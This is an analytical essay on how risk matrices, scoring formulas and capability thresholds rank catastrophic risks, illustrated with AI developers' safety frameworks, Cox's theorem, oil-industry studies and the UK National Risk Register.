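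The chipmaker NVIDIA developed the 1-to-64 index described earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains the version that has applied since August 2025 and includes a table of points for each component. Likelihood earns from 1 point (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability earn between 0.5 and 2 points each, so severity and observability can each reach 4. Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but the table doesn't define what probability counts as "medium" or "low".

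The formula leaves out the number of people harmed, so a hazard that permanently injures one person can get the same score as one that kills millions. The worst possible hazard scores 16 if its probability is very low (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a high-probability hazard that is middling in every other respect (4 × 2 × 2). A sample entry gives disinformation a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards, but no combination of points in the table gives 49; the nearest possible score is 48. The entry is only a template, but it would be a poor guide for an engineer learning to use the index.

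NVIDIA uses a separate category, from MR1 to MR5, rather than the index to determine who has to approve a model. The category is set by the highest of three ratings, for the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. An MR4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of a business unit, and an MR5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. A frontier model would be MR5, although NVIDIA says it isn't currently developing one. Restricting a model to a well-tested use can lower its category, but ordinary safeguards don't.

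Neither company's ratings include a "global" level or replace likelihood with vulnerability. NVIDIA scores speed of onset, one of Koessler and Schuett's suggested criteria for vulnerability, but multiplies it by likelihood. Koessler and Schuett also suggest assessing the sources of a catastrophe, which is closer to what most large developers now do, though developers could easily have come up with this on their own.

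### Developers that use capability thresholds

Many safety frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards, and explains how to detect when a model reaches them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. For weapons, Meta considers "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone trying to carry out the scenario.

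With a threshold like this, the AI company would test whether its model gives users substantial help with a biological weapon. If the model did, the company would have to add safeguards whether it put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Severity would matter mostly when the company chose which scenarios to guard against. The company would not have to estimate a probability, but it would also never have to state how much risk it was accepting.

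### Missing risk tolerances

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept. On a matrix, it is the boundary between the cells that allow a release and the cells that don't. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked for such limits in the frameworks of 12 developers. The reviewers scored each framework on 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. None of the 12 developers expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, documented how it had set its tolerance, or published probability or severity scores for its models of how a catastrophe could happen.

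Some developers put numbers on severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These definitions don't include an acceptable probability. If a disaster would kill 5,000 people, a 1 in 100 annual chance means 50 expected deaths a year, while a 1 in 1 million annual chance means 0.005. The public can't tell from a severity definition which of those chances a company would accept.

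Cohere's results show that rating risks and setting a limit on them are separate tasks. It received the highest score, 75%, for prioritising severe and probable risks, but the lowest for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the review that covers tolerances. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

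The percentages depend on the reviewers' idea of a good framework. The reviewers work or worked at SaferAI, and they took their benchmark from a proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos. That proposal defines a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so a company that relies on capability thresholds is bound to score badly on that criterion. The reviewers also judged published commitments, not what companies do internally, and Google has since issued a new version of its framework. But none of the 12 documents states a probability, and that finding doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

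Developers themselves treat acceptable risk as an unsettled question. In *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the matters its members are still working on, and says that deciding them requires inclusive public discussion. In its AI safety report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks first in its chapter on gaps.

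## Why ratings can put risks in the wrong order

A limit on acceptable risk is only useful if the ratings are in roughly the right order. Suppose one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Under a US military safety standard, both spills arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and 10 pounds is at least a marginal one. The second machine therefore gets a "high" rating and the first gets "medium", even though the first loses more fuel.

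Krisper takes this example of misranking from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which started a long dispute over the technique. Multiplying scores causes some misranking, but Cox showed that the grid does too, so better arithmetic can't remove it entirely.

### Three rules for a sensible matrix

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains the proofs with equal-risk curves. Both scales run from 0 to 1, where a consequence of 1 is the worst outcome the matrix covers. An equal-risk curve joins points with the same expected loss, which is probability multiplied by consequence. For example, a probability of 0.8 with a consequence of 0.25 gives 0.2, and so does a probability of 0.4 with a consequence of 0.5. The curve slopes downwards because a worse consequence needs a lower probability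 to give the same expected loss. Cell boundaries are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

Since no grid can match expected losses exactly, Cox asked what a sensible matrix should achieve at a minimum. He proposed three rules, with green as the lowest rating, red as the highest and at least one possible colour in between:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
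- Betweenness: if the likelihood and consequence of a risk both rise steadily, it can't go from green to red without passing through an intermediate cell.
- Consistent colouring: risks of the same size should have the same colour. No grid can manage this everywhere, so Cox applied it only to the extremes. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The test for green is the mirror image. A cell gets an intermediate colour only if it lies between red and green cells, or if it contains both risks larger than some in red cells and risks smaller than some in green ones.

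These are modest demands. Weak consistency, for instance, allows any amount of misranking between yellow and the other two colours.

Cox's first lemma (a preliminary result used to prove a theorem) is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell has a red cell directly to its right, and their shared edge is at a consequence of 0.5, running from a probability of 0.5 up to 1. The curve of points with the same expected loss as the middle of that edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. For example, a point just inside the green cell near the top of the edge has an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.95, or about 0.47, while a point just inside the red cell near the bottom has 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The green risk is larger, which breaks weak consistency. A horizontal edge causes the same problem.

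The argument applies to any two neighbouring cells with different ratings. Every matrix with more than one rating can therefore misrank some pair of risks, and designers can only choose where in the matrix those errors occur.

The second lemma is that if the bottom left cell is green, no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. Every cell in the bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so each contains risks with a smaller expected loss than some risks in the green cell. If one of those cells were red, some risks would be rated red despite having a smaller expected loss than some green risks. For example, on a grid divided into thirds, a green risk at 0.3 on both scales has an expected loss of 0.09, while a risk in the bottom right cell with a consequence of 0.9 and a probability of 0.01 has an expected loss of only 0.009. The same reasoning applies to the left column,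 where the consequence reaches zero.

### The only colouring for a three-by-three grid

By Cox's theorem, if a matrix obeys all three rules, every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom is red.

The first part relies on equal-risk curves close to zero, which run only through the left column and bottom row, where the second lemma rules out red. Consistent colouring then favours green for those cells, and the full proof uses betweenness to rule out an intermediate colour. The second part follows from the first lemma, which forbids a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. A red cell in the second row would share an edge with the green cell below it, and a red cell in the second column would share one with the green cell to its left.

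On a 3×3 grid, this leaves the top right cell as the only one that can be red. The two cells that share an edge with it can't be green. The centre cell touches its corner, so a rising line could pass straight from one to the other, and betweenness means that the centre can't be green either. All three must be yellow, and only one colouring is possible:

| Probability | Consequence: 0 to ⅓ | Consequence: ⅓ to ⅔ | Consequence: ⅔ to 1 |
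|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

Because of its bottom row, such a matrix can obey all three rules and still put the larger of two catastrophic risks in the lowest category. Suppose a consequence of 1 stands for 10 million deaths. A 30% chance of killing 10 million people is rated green, the lowest category, although its expected loss is 3 million deaths. A 35% chance of killing 3.5 million people has an expected loss of only about 1.2 million deaths, yet it is rated yellow.

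The whole bottom row has to be green, however severe the harm, because each cell has only one colour and the cell for 10 million deaths includes a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 million deaths, which is an expected loss of 0.01 deaths. The size of the resulting error depends on the range of probabilities the row covers. If it covered only probabilities below 1 in a million, a green risk could have an expected loss of at most 10 deaths. This is a practical reason for IEC 31010's advice to extend the likelihood scale downwards.

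The small matrix in the opening example has the same problem. Its bottom row covers every likelihood below 1 in 100, including zero. Cox's full theorem doesn't apply because the top severity level has no upper limit, but the second lemma does. The AI company can't change its biological weapon risk from medium to high without rating some trivial risks above larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 million deaths would also be rated high, above a 1 in 200 chance of five deaths, which is rated low despite its larger expected loss (0.025 deaths compared with 0.01).

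The permitted 3×3 colouring also reliably ranks few pairs of risks. One risk is guaranteed to be larger than another only if it is rated red and the other green. If two risks are placed at random on the grid, the chance that one is red and the other green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs (for example, less than 10%).

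Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk depends on how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes as well as on their likelihood and size. A board might reasonably consider one disaster with a million deaths worse than a thousand accidents with a thousand deaths each, even though the total number of deaths is the same. Wall is right that such preferences can change which of two risks should come first, so a ranking that departs from expected loss is not always mistaken.

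The lemmas hold despite this objection. The argument about shared edges works for any smooth measure on which a risk gets worse as its likelihood or severity increases. The argument about the bottom row also requires the risk to approach zero as its likelihood does. A board can care far more about catastrophes than expected loss implies and still accept both assumptions. Its curves of equal risk would have different shapes, but they still wouldn't fit the matrix's rectangular cells.

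### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also found a case in which a matrix misranks risks so often that it is "worse than useless". Someone who followed its ratings would do worse than someone who tossed a coin.

The example uses a 2×2 grid with both scales cut at 0.5. A risk is high if it is above 0.5 on both scales, low if it is below 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. All the risks lie on a straight line where worse harms are less likely:

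probability = 0.75 − consequence

| Consequence | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk in the table has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and the same holds along the whole line. If the consequence is c, the expected loss is c × (0.75 − c), which peaks at about 0.141 when c is 0.375 and falls equally on both sides. The low cell covers consequences between 0.25 and 0.5, where the expected loss is above 0.125. The medium cells cover the two ends of the line, where it is below 0.125. A manager who ranked the medium risk above the low one would therefore be wrong every time, but would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Replacing 0.75 with any other number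 between 0.5 and 1 gives the same result.

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, replies that organisations rarely if ever use 2×2 grids. A larger grid helps, but how much depends on how its cells are coloured. With the only 3×3 colouring that obeys Cox's rules, the ratings on this line are correct but barely distinguish between risks, because eight-ninths of the line is green and the rest is yellow. Many organisations use a more symmetrical pattern, like the one in the opening example, where the top left and bottom right cells are medium. If both scales are cut into thirds, that pattern still misorders risks badly, because two-thirds of the medium points on the line have a smaller expected loss than every low point.

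Cox's straight line is more open to question than the size of the grid. Likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because safety work tends to make the worst accidents rarer. An AI company's list of risks probably has the same pattern, with frequent small harms and improbable disasters. But on Cox's line the worst harms become very unlikely while their severity never exceeds 0.75, so their expected losses are small and the matrix overrates them. A real catastrophe can be a thousand times less likely than an ordinary accident and a million times worse, which makes its expected loss a thousand times larger. A matrix that gives it a low rating makes the opposite error. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to check a matrix, but it doesn't show on its own that the ratings are worse than chance.

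Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They rated 12 infections that a blood transfusion might pass on, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each infection was, mostly among blood donors. They judged severity themselves on five levels adapted from British health service criteria, with values from 10 for trivial illness to 100,000 for fatal disease. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency. A value of −1 would mean that frequency fell with every step up in severity.

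The matrix did well on the real infections. Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, was rated medium and had an expected loss of 90 (in the study's own severity units). The largest expected loss among infections rated low was 3, for the mild TT virus. But none of the 12 infections reached either of the top two ratings, so the data provided only a limited test. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the data and generated four artificial points to fill a gap in the middle. Two of these points were rated medium, even though their expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5 were smaller than that of TT virus, which was rated low.

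They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical relevance to these data. They advised public health officials to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

That mild verdict seems fair, but the study is weak evidence for or against matrices. The only misranking depended on artificial points, and the good performance on judgements about severity. In the study's figures, the expected loss from Epstein-Barr virus is 900 times that from HIV (90 against 0.1), because HIV was extremely rare among donors and is counted as only a thousand times as severe as Epstein-Barr. Someone who thought HIV was a million times as severe would reverse that order and conclude that the same matrix had failed.

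### Scores and boundaries in the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how engineers use matrices. They searched a database of oil and gas papers and narrowed 527 results to 30 papers published since 2000 that recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. Because the sample includes only supporters of the technique, it shows what they consider good work, but not how often matrices lead to bad decisions across the industry.

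All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules, and eight used a structure that could rank a rare disaster below several smaller risks. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example in which a 5% chance of losing $250 million is rated yellow. Its expected loss is $12.5 million, which is more than that of any red risk in the example. The largest of those is $11.25 million, from a 45% chance of losing $25 million. An engineer who followed the colours would deal with every red risk before the yellow one.

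Thomas and colleagues then took three possible outcomes of a drilling problem from one published matrix, which had six levels on each scale. Most papers give the worst level the highest number, but five of the 30 gave it the lowest, so they multiplied the scores under both numberings. The losses below are single values they chose for a later test, and the expected losses are calculated from those values.

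| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The blowout ranks last when 6 is the worst score and the highest score comes first, but it ranks first when 1 is the worst and the lowest score comes first, even though the well is the same. The more common convention also ranks the risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses.

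Talbot objects that these outcomes are too vague for any tool to assess, because a well-control problem could have many causes and consequences. More specific descriptions would help the assessors but wouldn't prevent the reversal, which comes from multiplying the scores. Talbot agrees that multiplication sets a matrix up to fail and says the problem is easy to fix.

Adding the scores fixes the reversal. Flipping a six-level scale turns each score into 7 minus that score, so every total becomes 14 minus the old total, and the order is the same when the list is read from the other end. But adding still ranks the drilling fluid first here, with 9 points against 8 for each of the others, although it has the smallest expected loss. This happens because the steps are uneven, as with the leaking car and plane. Near the top of the probability scale, each level starts at about twice the one before,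 while each level of loss starts at about four or five times the one before.

Thomas and colleagues also tested what happens when designers move the boundaries between levels. They kept the lowest probability level at 1% or below and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. They then varied that multiple while leaving the loss scale unchanged. The scores below follow from their boundaries, with 6 as the worst level:

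| Multiple | Two of the probability boundaries | Drilling fluid | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.6% and 9.9% | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 4.8% and 10.6% | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 5.1% and 11.4% | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Well control, with a probability of 10%, goes from first to last when one boundary moves from 9.9% to 10.6%. The blowout, at 5%, then drops from joint first to last when another boundary moves from 4.8% to 5.1%. No engineer could defend either position of a boundary as more correct than the other. The example is unusually sensitive because the probabilities lie so close to the boundaries, but people often estimate in round numbers and designers often put boundaries at round numbers too. Adding the scores would limit each change in score to a single point but wouldn't prevent it.

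Their third test measured how far scores distort the quantities behind them. They adapted the "lie factor", which Edward Tufte and a co-author proposed in 1983 for misleading graphs:

lie factor = proportional change in the value ÷ proportional change in the score

In the drilling matrix, going from the third to the fourth level of loss raises the midpoint from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, but raises the score from 3 to 4, an increase of only 33%. The lie factor is the ratio of these increases, 3.8 ÷ 0.333, or 11.4. It would be 1 if the score rose in proportion to the loss. Thomas and colleagues calculated average lie factors for nine papers, and all nine were above 1 on at least one scale. In the most extreme paper, the factor was 96 for consequence and 5,935 for probability.

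These lie factors are a poor guide to misranking, because scores with high lie factors can still put risks in nearly the right order. A scale on which each level is ten times the last has high lie factors by design. Going from level 4 to level 5 raises the value by 900% but the score by only 25%, so the lie factor is 36. This will badly mislead someone who reads a 5 as slightly worse than a 4, but not someone who knows that each point means ten times as much.

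### What tenfold scales repair

How nearly right the order is can be worked out exactly. In the AI company's five-by-five matrix, suppose each level covers the tenfold band up to the figure in its label. Likelihood level 1 then runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year, and consequence level 5 runs from 1 million to 10 million deaths. If s is the sum of the two scores, the earlier formula gives a risk at the top of both bands an expected loss of 10^(s − 4) deaths a year. A risk at the bottom of both bands has a hundredth of that, so for every total:

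10^(s − 6) ≤ expected deaths a year ≤ 10^(s − 4)

A total of 6 therefore covers 1 to 100 expected deaths a year, 7 covers 10 to 1,000, and 8 covers 100 to 10,000. Because the ranges for 6 and 7 overlap, risks with those totals can be in the wrong order. For example, a 9 in 1 million chance of 9 million deaths scores 6 and has an expected loss of 81 deaths a year, while a 2 in 10,000 chance of 200,000 deaths scores 7 and has an expected loss of 40. The ranges for 6 and 8 meet only at 100, so a risk that scores 8 is never smaller than one that scores 6. Only risks with neighbouring totals can be misranked, and the lower-ranked risk can be at most ten times as large as the other.

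The lemma about the bottom row also fails on this scale, because its proof requires a row that reaches down to zero and this one stops at 1 in a million. The smallest risk in the bottom right cell is a 1 in a million chance of 1 million deaths, which is an expected loss of 1 death. Every low cell in the company's matrix has a total of 4 or less and an expected loss of at most 1 death, so the bottom right cell can have any rating, including the highest. The same is true of a new column for up to 100 million deaths. Its bottom cell would have a total of 7, which is high on the company's scale, and weak consistency would still hold.

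Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes for this kind of problem, arguing that they make hazards of very different sizes easier to distinguish and categorise. Levine used a hypothetical example and examined how such a matrix performs under earlier design rules. This supports the design, but it isn't evidence that companies with logarithmic matrices make better decisions.

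For the blood-transfusion data, Vatanpour and colleagues used roughly tenfold levels, six for frequency and five for severity, but coloured the cells by judgement. Adding the scores instead would have given TT virus a total of 7 and the two troublesome artificial points 6 each, which is the right order. The totals would also have put all 12 infections in order of expected loss, apart from ties. This is a weak test, because each severity level had only one value and so only frequency could vary within a cell. But it does show that the misranking came from the colours, since the levels were the same.

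Careful design makes a matrix's ranking errors small and predictable but doesn't eliminate them, because neighbouring totals overlap. Primatech, which publishes technical notes on process safety, goes too far in advising practitioners that they can avoid ranking reversals by working out the risk model behind a matrix and carefully mapping the levels onto ratings.

Even that assurance depends on the limits of the bottom likelihood row and the top severity level. If assessors put everything below 1 in a million into the bottom row for lack of a lower one, that row extends to zero again and the second lemma applies. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10 million deaths would be rated medium, although its expected loss is a hundredth of a death a year. An open-ended top severity level causes the opposite error by underrating the largest disasters. The company needs extra rows and columns for such risks,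 or a separate list for anything off the scale. No choice of scale can correct a wrong estimate. If assessors underestimate a likelihood a thousandfold, the total will be three points too low.

Weather forecasters face the same problem when the lowest likelihood category includes zero. The UK Met Office publishes a matrix in which some cells in the lowest likelihood row give a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that this would mean a permanent warning if taken literally, because severe weather is always at least "unlikely". They make the whole bottom row "no warning", as Cox's theorem requires. They add that the Met Office avoids permanent warnings in practice by requiring some small positive likelihood, which is the same fix as starting the likelihood scale above zero.

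Taggart and Wilke's own version of the risk matrix would need changes to suit catastrophes. Their example for heavy rain puts all probabilities below 10% in the bottom row, so a 9% chance of extreme rain doesn't trigger a warning by itself, but a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe would be an emergency.

Rating each severity category separately can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse. The first produces no warning because every likelihood is below 10%, while the second produces a yellow warning even though it is less threatening. Taggart and Wilke instead propose estimating the likelihood of rain that is at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme, then issuing the highest resulting warning. The first forecast then has a 27% chance of at least moderate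 rain, so it also gets at least a yellow warning. This method would also work well for an AI company, which could estimate the chance that a pathogen kills at least 10,000 people, at least 100,000 and so on, then use the highest rating.

### The matrix as a first screen

Defenders of the matrix can accept most of this but reply that they don't need an exact order if they only use the matrix to decide which risks deserve a closer look. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends it for this early screening. Talbot argues more broadly that a rating doesn't have to determine how money is spent, because under ISO 31000 people evaluate a risk after they have analysed it. Talbot adds that a competent assessor would know that earthquakes and workplace falls need different treatment even if both are rated medium.

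Some critics of risk matrices still allow for their use. Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Thomas and colleagues are much more hostile, but they allow in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* considers the argument that officials in a crisis are more likely to use a simple, transparent ranking that needs little data, but advises against relying mainly on one, partly because it can reverse the order that a numerical ranking would give.

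Thomas and colleagues knew of no published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and Talbot complains that researchers have hardly studied their benefits. He also points out that many successful organisations use them. That is reasonable evidence about everyday risks, where a bad method would soon cause visible losses, but it is almost no evidence about rare catastrophes, which a company could misjudge for its whole existence without finding out.

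However, the defence can be tested by checking how large a risk can be and still get a matrix's lowest rating. A screen can wrongly send a small risk for detailed analysis, which wastes some time, or wrongly drop a large one, which nobody may look at again. The second mistake is far more serious when the risk is a catastrophe.

On the 3×3 grid that obeys Cox's rules, a screen that drops low-rated risks can drop one almost a third as large as the largest risk on the scale. If the worst outcome is 10 million deaths, the screen could drop a 30% chance of that outcome while keeping a yellow risk with less than half the expected deaths. Companies should not screen for catastrophes this way. The 2×2 grid is worse if the risks lie on Cox's line, because a screen that keeps medium risks and drops low ones will always drop the largest.

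The AI company's tenfold matrix passes the test in theory. Its low cells never contain a risk above one expected death a year, provided that the totals determine the ratings, every likelihood and consequence falls within its scale, and the assessors choose the right bands. A safety team could meet all three conditions for familiar accidents with good records and at most a few hundred deaths. A tenfold matrix would then be a sensible first screen, and probably a better use of time than a detailed study of every hazard.

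For a rare catastrophe, the third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the company thinks the chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people is 1 in 100,000 a year, so it rates the risk low and doesn't study it further. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year and the rating should have been high. A detailed analysis might have revealed the mistake, but the company didn't do one because of its rough first estimate.

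The company could avoid this by screening on severity alone. Any risk that could credibly kill more than 10,000 people would go to detailed analysis whatever its estimated likelihood, and the matrix would sort the rest. People can imagine a scenario in which almost any capable model contributes to a disaster, so the company would still have to judge which scenarios are likely enough to be credible. That is much easier than choosing between a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

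## How categories hide the size of the largest harms

A company that screens risks by severity needs a scale that separates 10,000 deaths from one, and some published scales don't. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and safeguards, describes an example matrix in which assessors score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The lowest likelihood level covers any chance below 1%, and the highest severity level begins at one death or $10 million in damage.

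| Risk | Expected deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of one death | 0.005 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths | 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| 0.5% chance of 10 million deaths | 50,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

All three risks share a cell, although the expected loss at the bottom of the table is 10 million times the one at the top. A mild inconvenience to a user also scores 5 (5 × 1) if it is more than 90% likely. Critics of risk matrices use the term "range compression" for giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

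The scale is only an illustration, and it might suit a company whose product could never kill more than a few people. But Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalogue in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it, and copying can turn an example into a default.

### Levels with no outer limit

Every category loses some detail. If a cell has limits on all four sides, it is easy to work out how much:

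largest ÷ smallest expected loss = (highest ÷ lowest likelihood) × (highest ÷ lowest consequence)

For tenfold bands, this gives the UK Ministry of Defence's factor of 100. In many matrices, however, the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, and the highest severity band often has no upper limit. Either one makes the ratio unlimited, and both apply in the cell where rare catastrophes belong.

A likelihood row with no lower limit mostly includes trivial risks. If the row covers everything below 1%, no risk in it can have an expected loss above 1% of the worst consequence in its column. A severity level with no upper limit is more dangerous because it leaves the worst consequence, and therefore the expected loss, unbounded. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the oil industry study by Thomas and colleagues, gives an example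 whose top level covers every loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout, would go in the same category as one nearly 2,500 times smaller.

Designers compress the range again when they group many cells into a few ratings. In the AI company's tenfold matrix, "medium" covers totals of 5 and 6, which span 0.1 to 100 expected deaths a year. Two risks rated medium could therefore differ by up to a thousandfold in expected deaths.

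### How wide the scales have to be

A severity scale with ten levels, each spanning a tenfold range of deaths, covers everything from one death to all of humanity, so its top level can have an upper limit. With only eight levels, the top one starts at 10 million deaths and has to be open-ended to include anything above 100 million.

The likelihood scale has to be long too. Under the directors' earlier limit of one expected death a year, the matrix needs a row at 1 in 10 million a year for a disaster that would kill 10 million people, and a row at 1 in 8 billion for one that would kill all eight billion people.

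Eight severity levels and seven likelihood levels, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million, make 56 cells. The extra cells help little if the company keeps its four ratings. Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives 14 possible totals, so at least one rating has to cover four or more of them. If four consecutive totals share a rating, risks with that rating can differ by a factor of 100,000. The company can avoid most of this by reporting the total instead of the rating, or better still by reporting the two estimates behind it.

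### A severity scale that reaches 500 million deaths

Wisakanto and colleagues built their scales with AI catastrophes in mind. The table below uses their examples, and its last column shows how many times larger the top of each level is than the bottom.

| Severity level | Deaths, from | Example | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash | 20 |
| 2: Tragic | 20 | A plane crash | 35 |
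| 3: Severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks | 57 |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War | 88 |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War | 143 |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war | 16, up to the world's population |

The boundaries are rounded products of Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55), so the first five levels get progressively wider. Wisakanto and colleagues say this spacing reflects how the effects of AI can cascade through society to quite different scales. It may describe fairly how harm spreads, but many catastrophes would fall in the coarsest level, where four million deaths and 400 million deaths are both "extreme".

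The likelihood scale has eight tenfold levels, from above 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 million, and a ninth for events that are practically impossible. A table gives each combination of likelihood and severity a risk level from 0 to 9. This table handles the earlier examples much better than the 2024 catalogue's scale does, giving a 3 to a 0.5% chance of one death and a 5 to a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths.

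Very different risks still get the same score. A 1 in 50 million chance of a billion deaths and a 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths both get a 6, although the expected loss is 20 deaths for the first and 50,000 for the second.

The likelihood scale also has a gap. The "practically impossible" level covers likelihoods up to 1 in a trillion, and the next level begins at 1 in 100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people falls between them, although its expected loss is eight deaths. An assessor would score this risk 6 after rounding the likelihood up, or 0 after rounding it down.

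Two entries in the severity table look like misprints. Level 4 begins at $40 billion in damage, but it would begin at $400 billion if it followed the lower levels' ratio of $10 million per death. The threshold for lost jobs is 12 million at level 4 but 15,000 at level 5. Both entries are easy to correct, but an assessor who took the table literally could rate the loss of 20,000 jobs as "extreme".

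### The UK National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified UK assessment of national emergencies. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it includes 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios, on a matrix with five levels per axis. The likelihood levels run from below 0.2% to above 25%, over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two years for deliberate attacks.

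The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, describes both scales as logarithmic, with each likelihood level about five times the previous one. The boxes on its matrix get larger as the risk increases, similar to a design that Sutherland and Protopopescu tested on the public in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*

Five levels with steps of that size cover only a limited range of harm. In the 2023 edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, "catastrophic" risks were those associated with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. In a country of almost 70 million people, the largest disaster in that level could kill nearly 70,000 times as many people as the smallest. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill is in the same cell as a failure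 of the drinking water supply, and the matrix doesn't show whether one is twice or a hundred times as bad as the other.

The likelihood scale may have a lower limit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older, undated method paper for the classified assessment. In that paper, an accident or natural hazard is generally included only if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the coming year. If that rule still applies, the lowest level covers yearly chances from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,500, a fortyfold range.

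A minimum likelihood limits compression by excluding risks that fall below it. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that killed everyone in the country would not qualify, despite an expected loss of about 70 deaths a year. A 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident that killed 2,000 people would qualify, although its expected loss is only 0.4 deaths. Deliberate attacks can qualify without a numerical likelihood if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry them out and that the UK is vulnerable. Officials can also exclude a risk if there isn't enough evidence to assess it, which would be the case for many AI harms.

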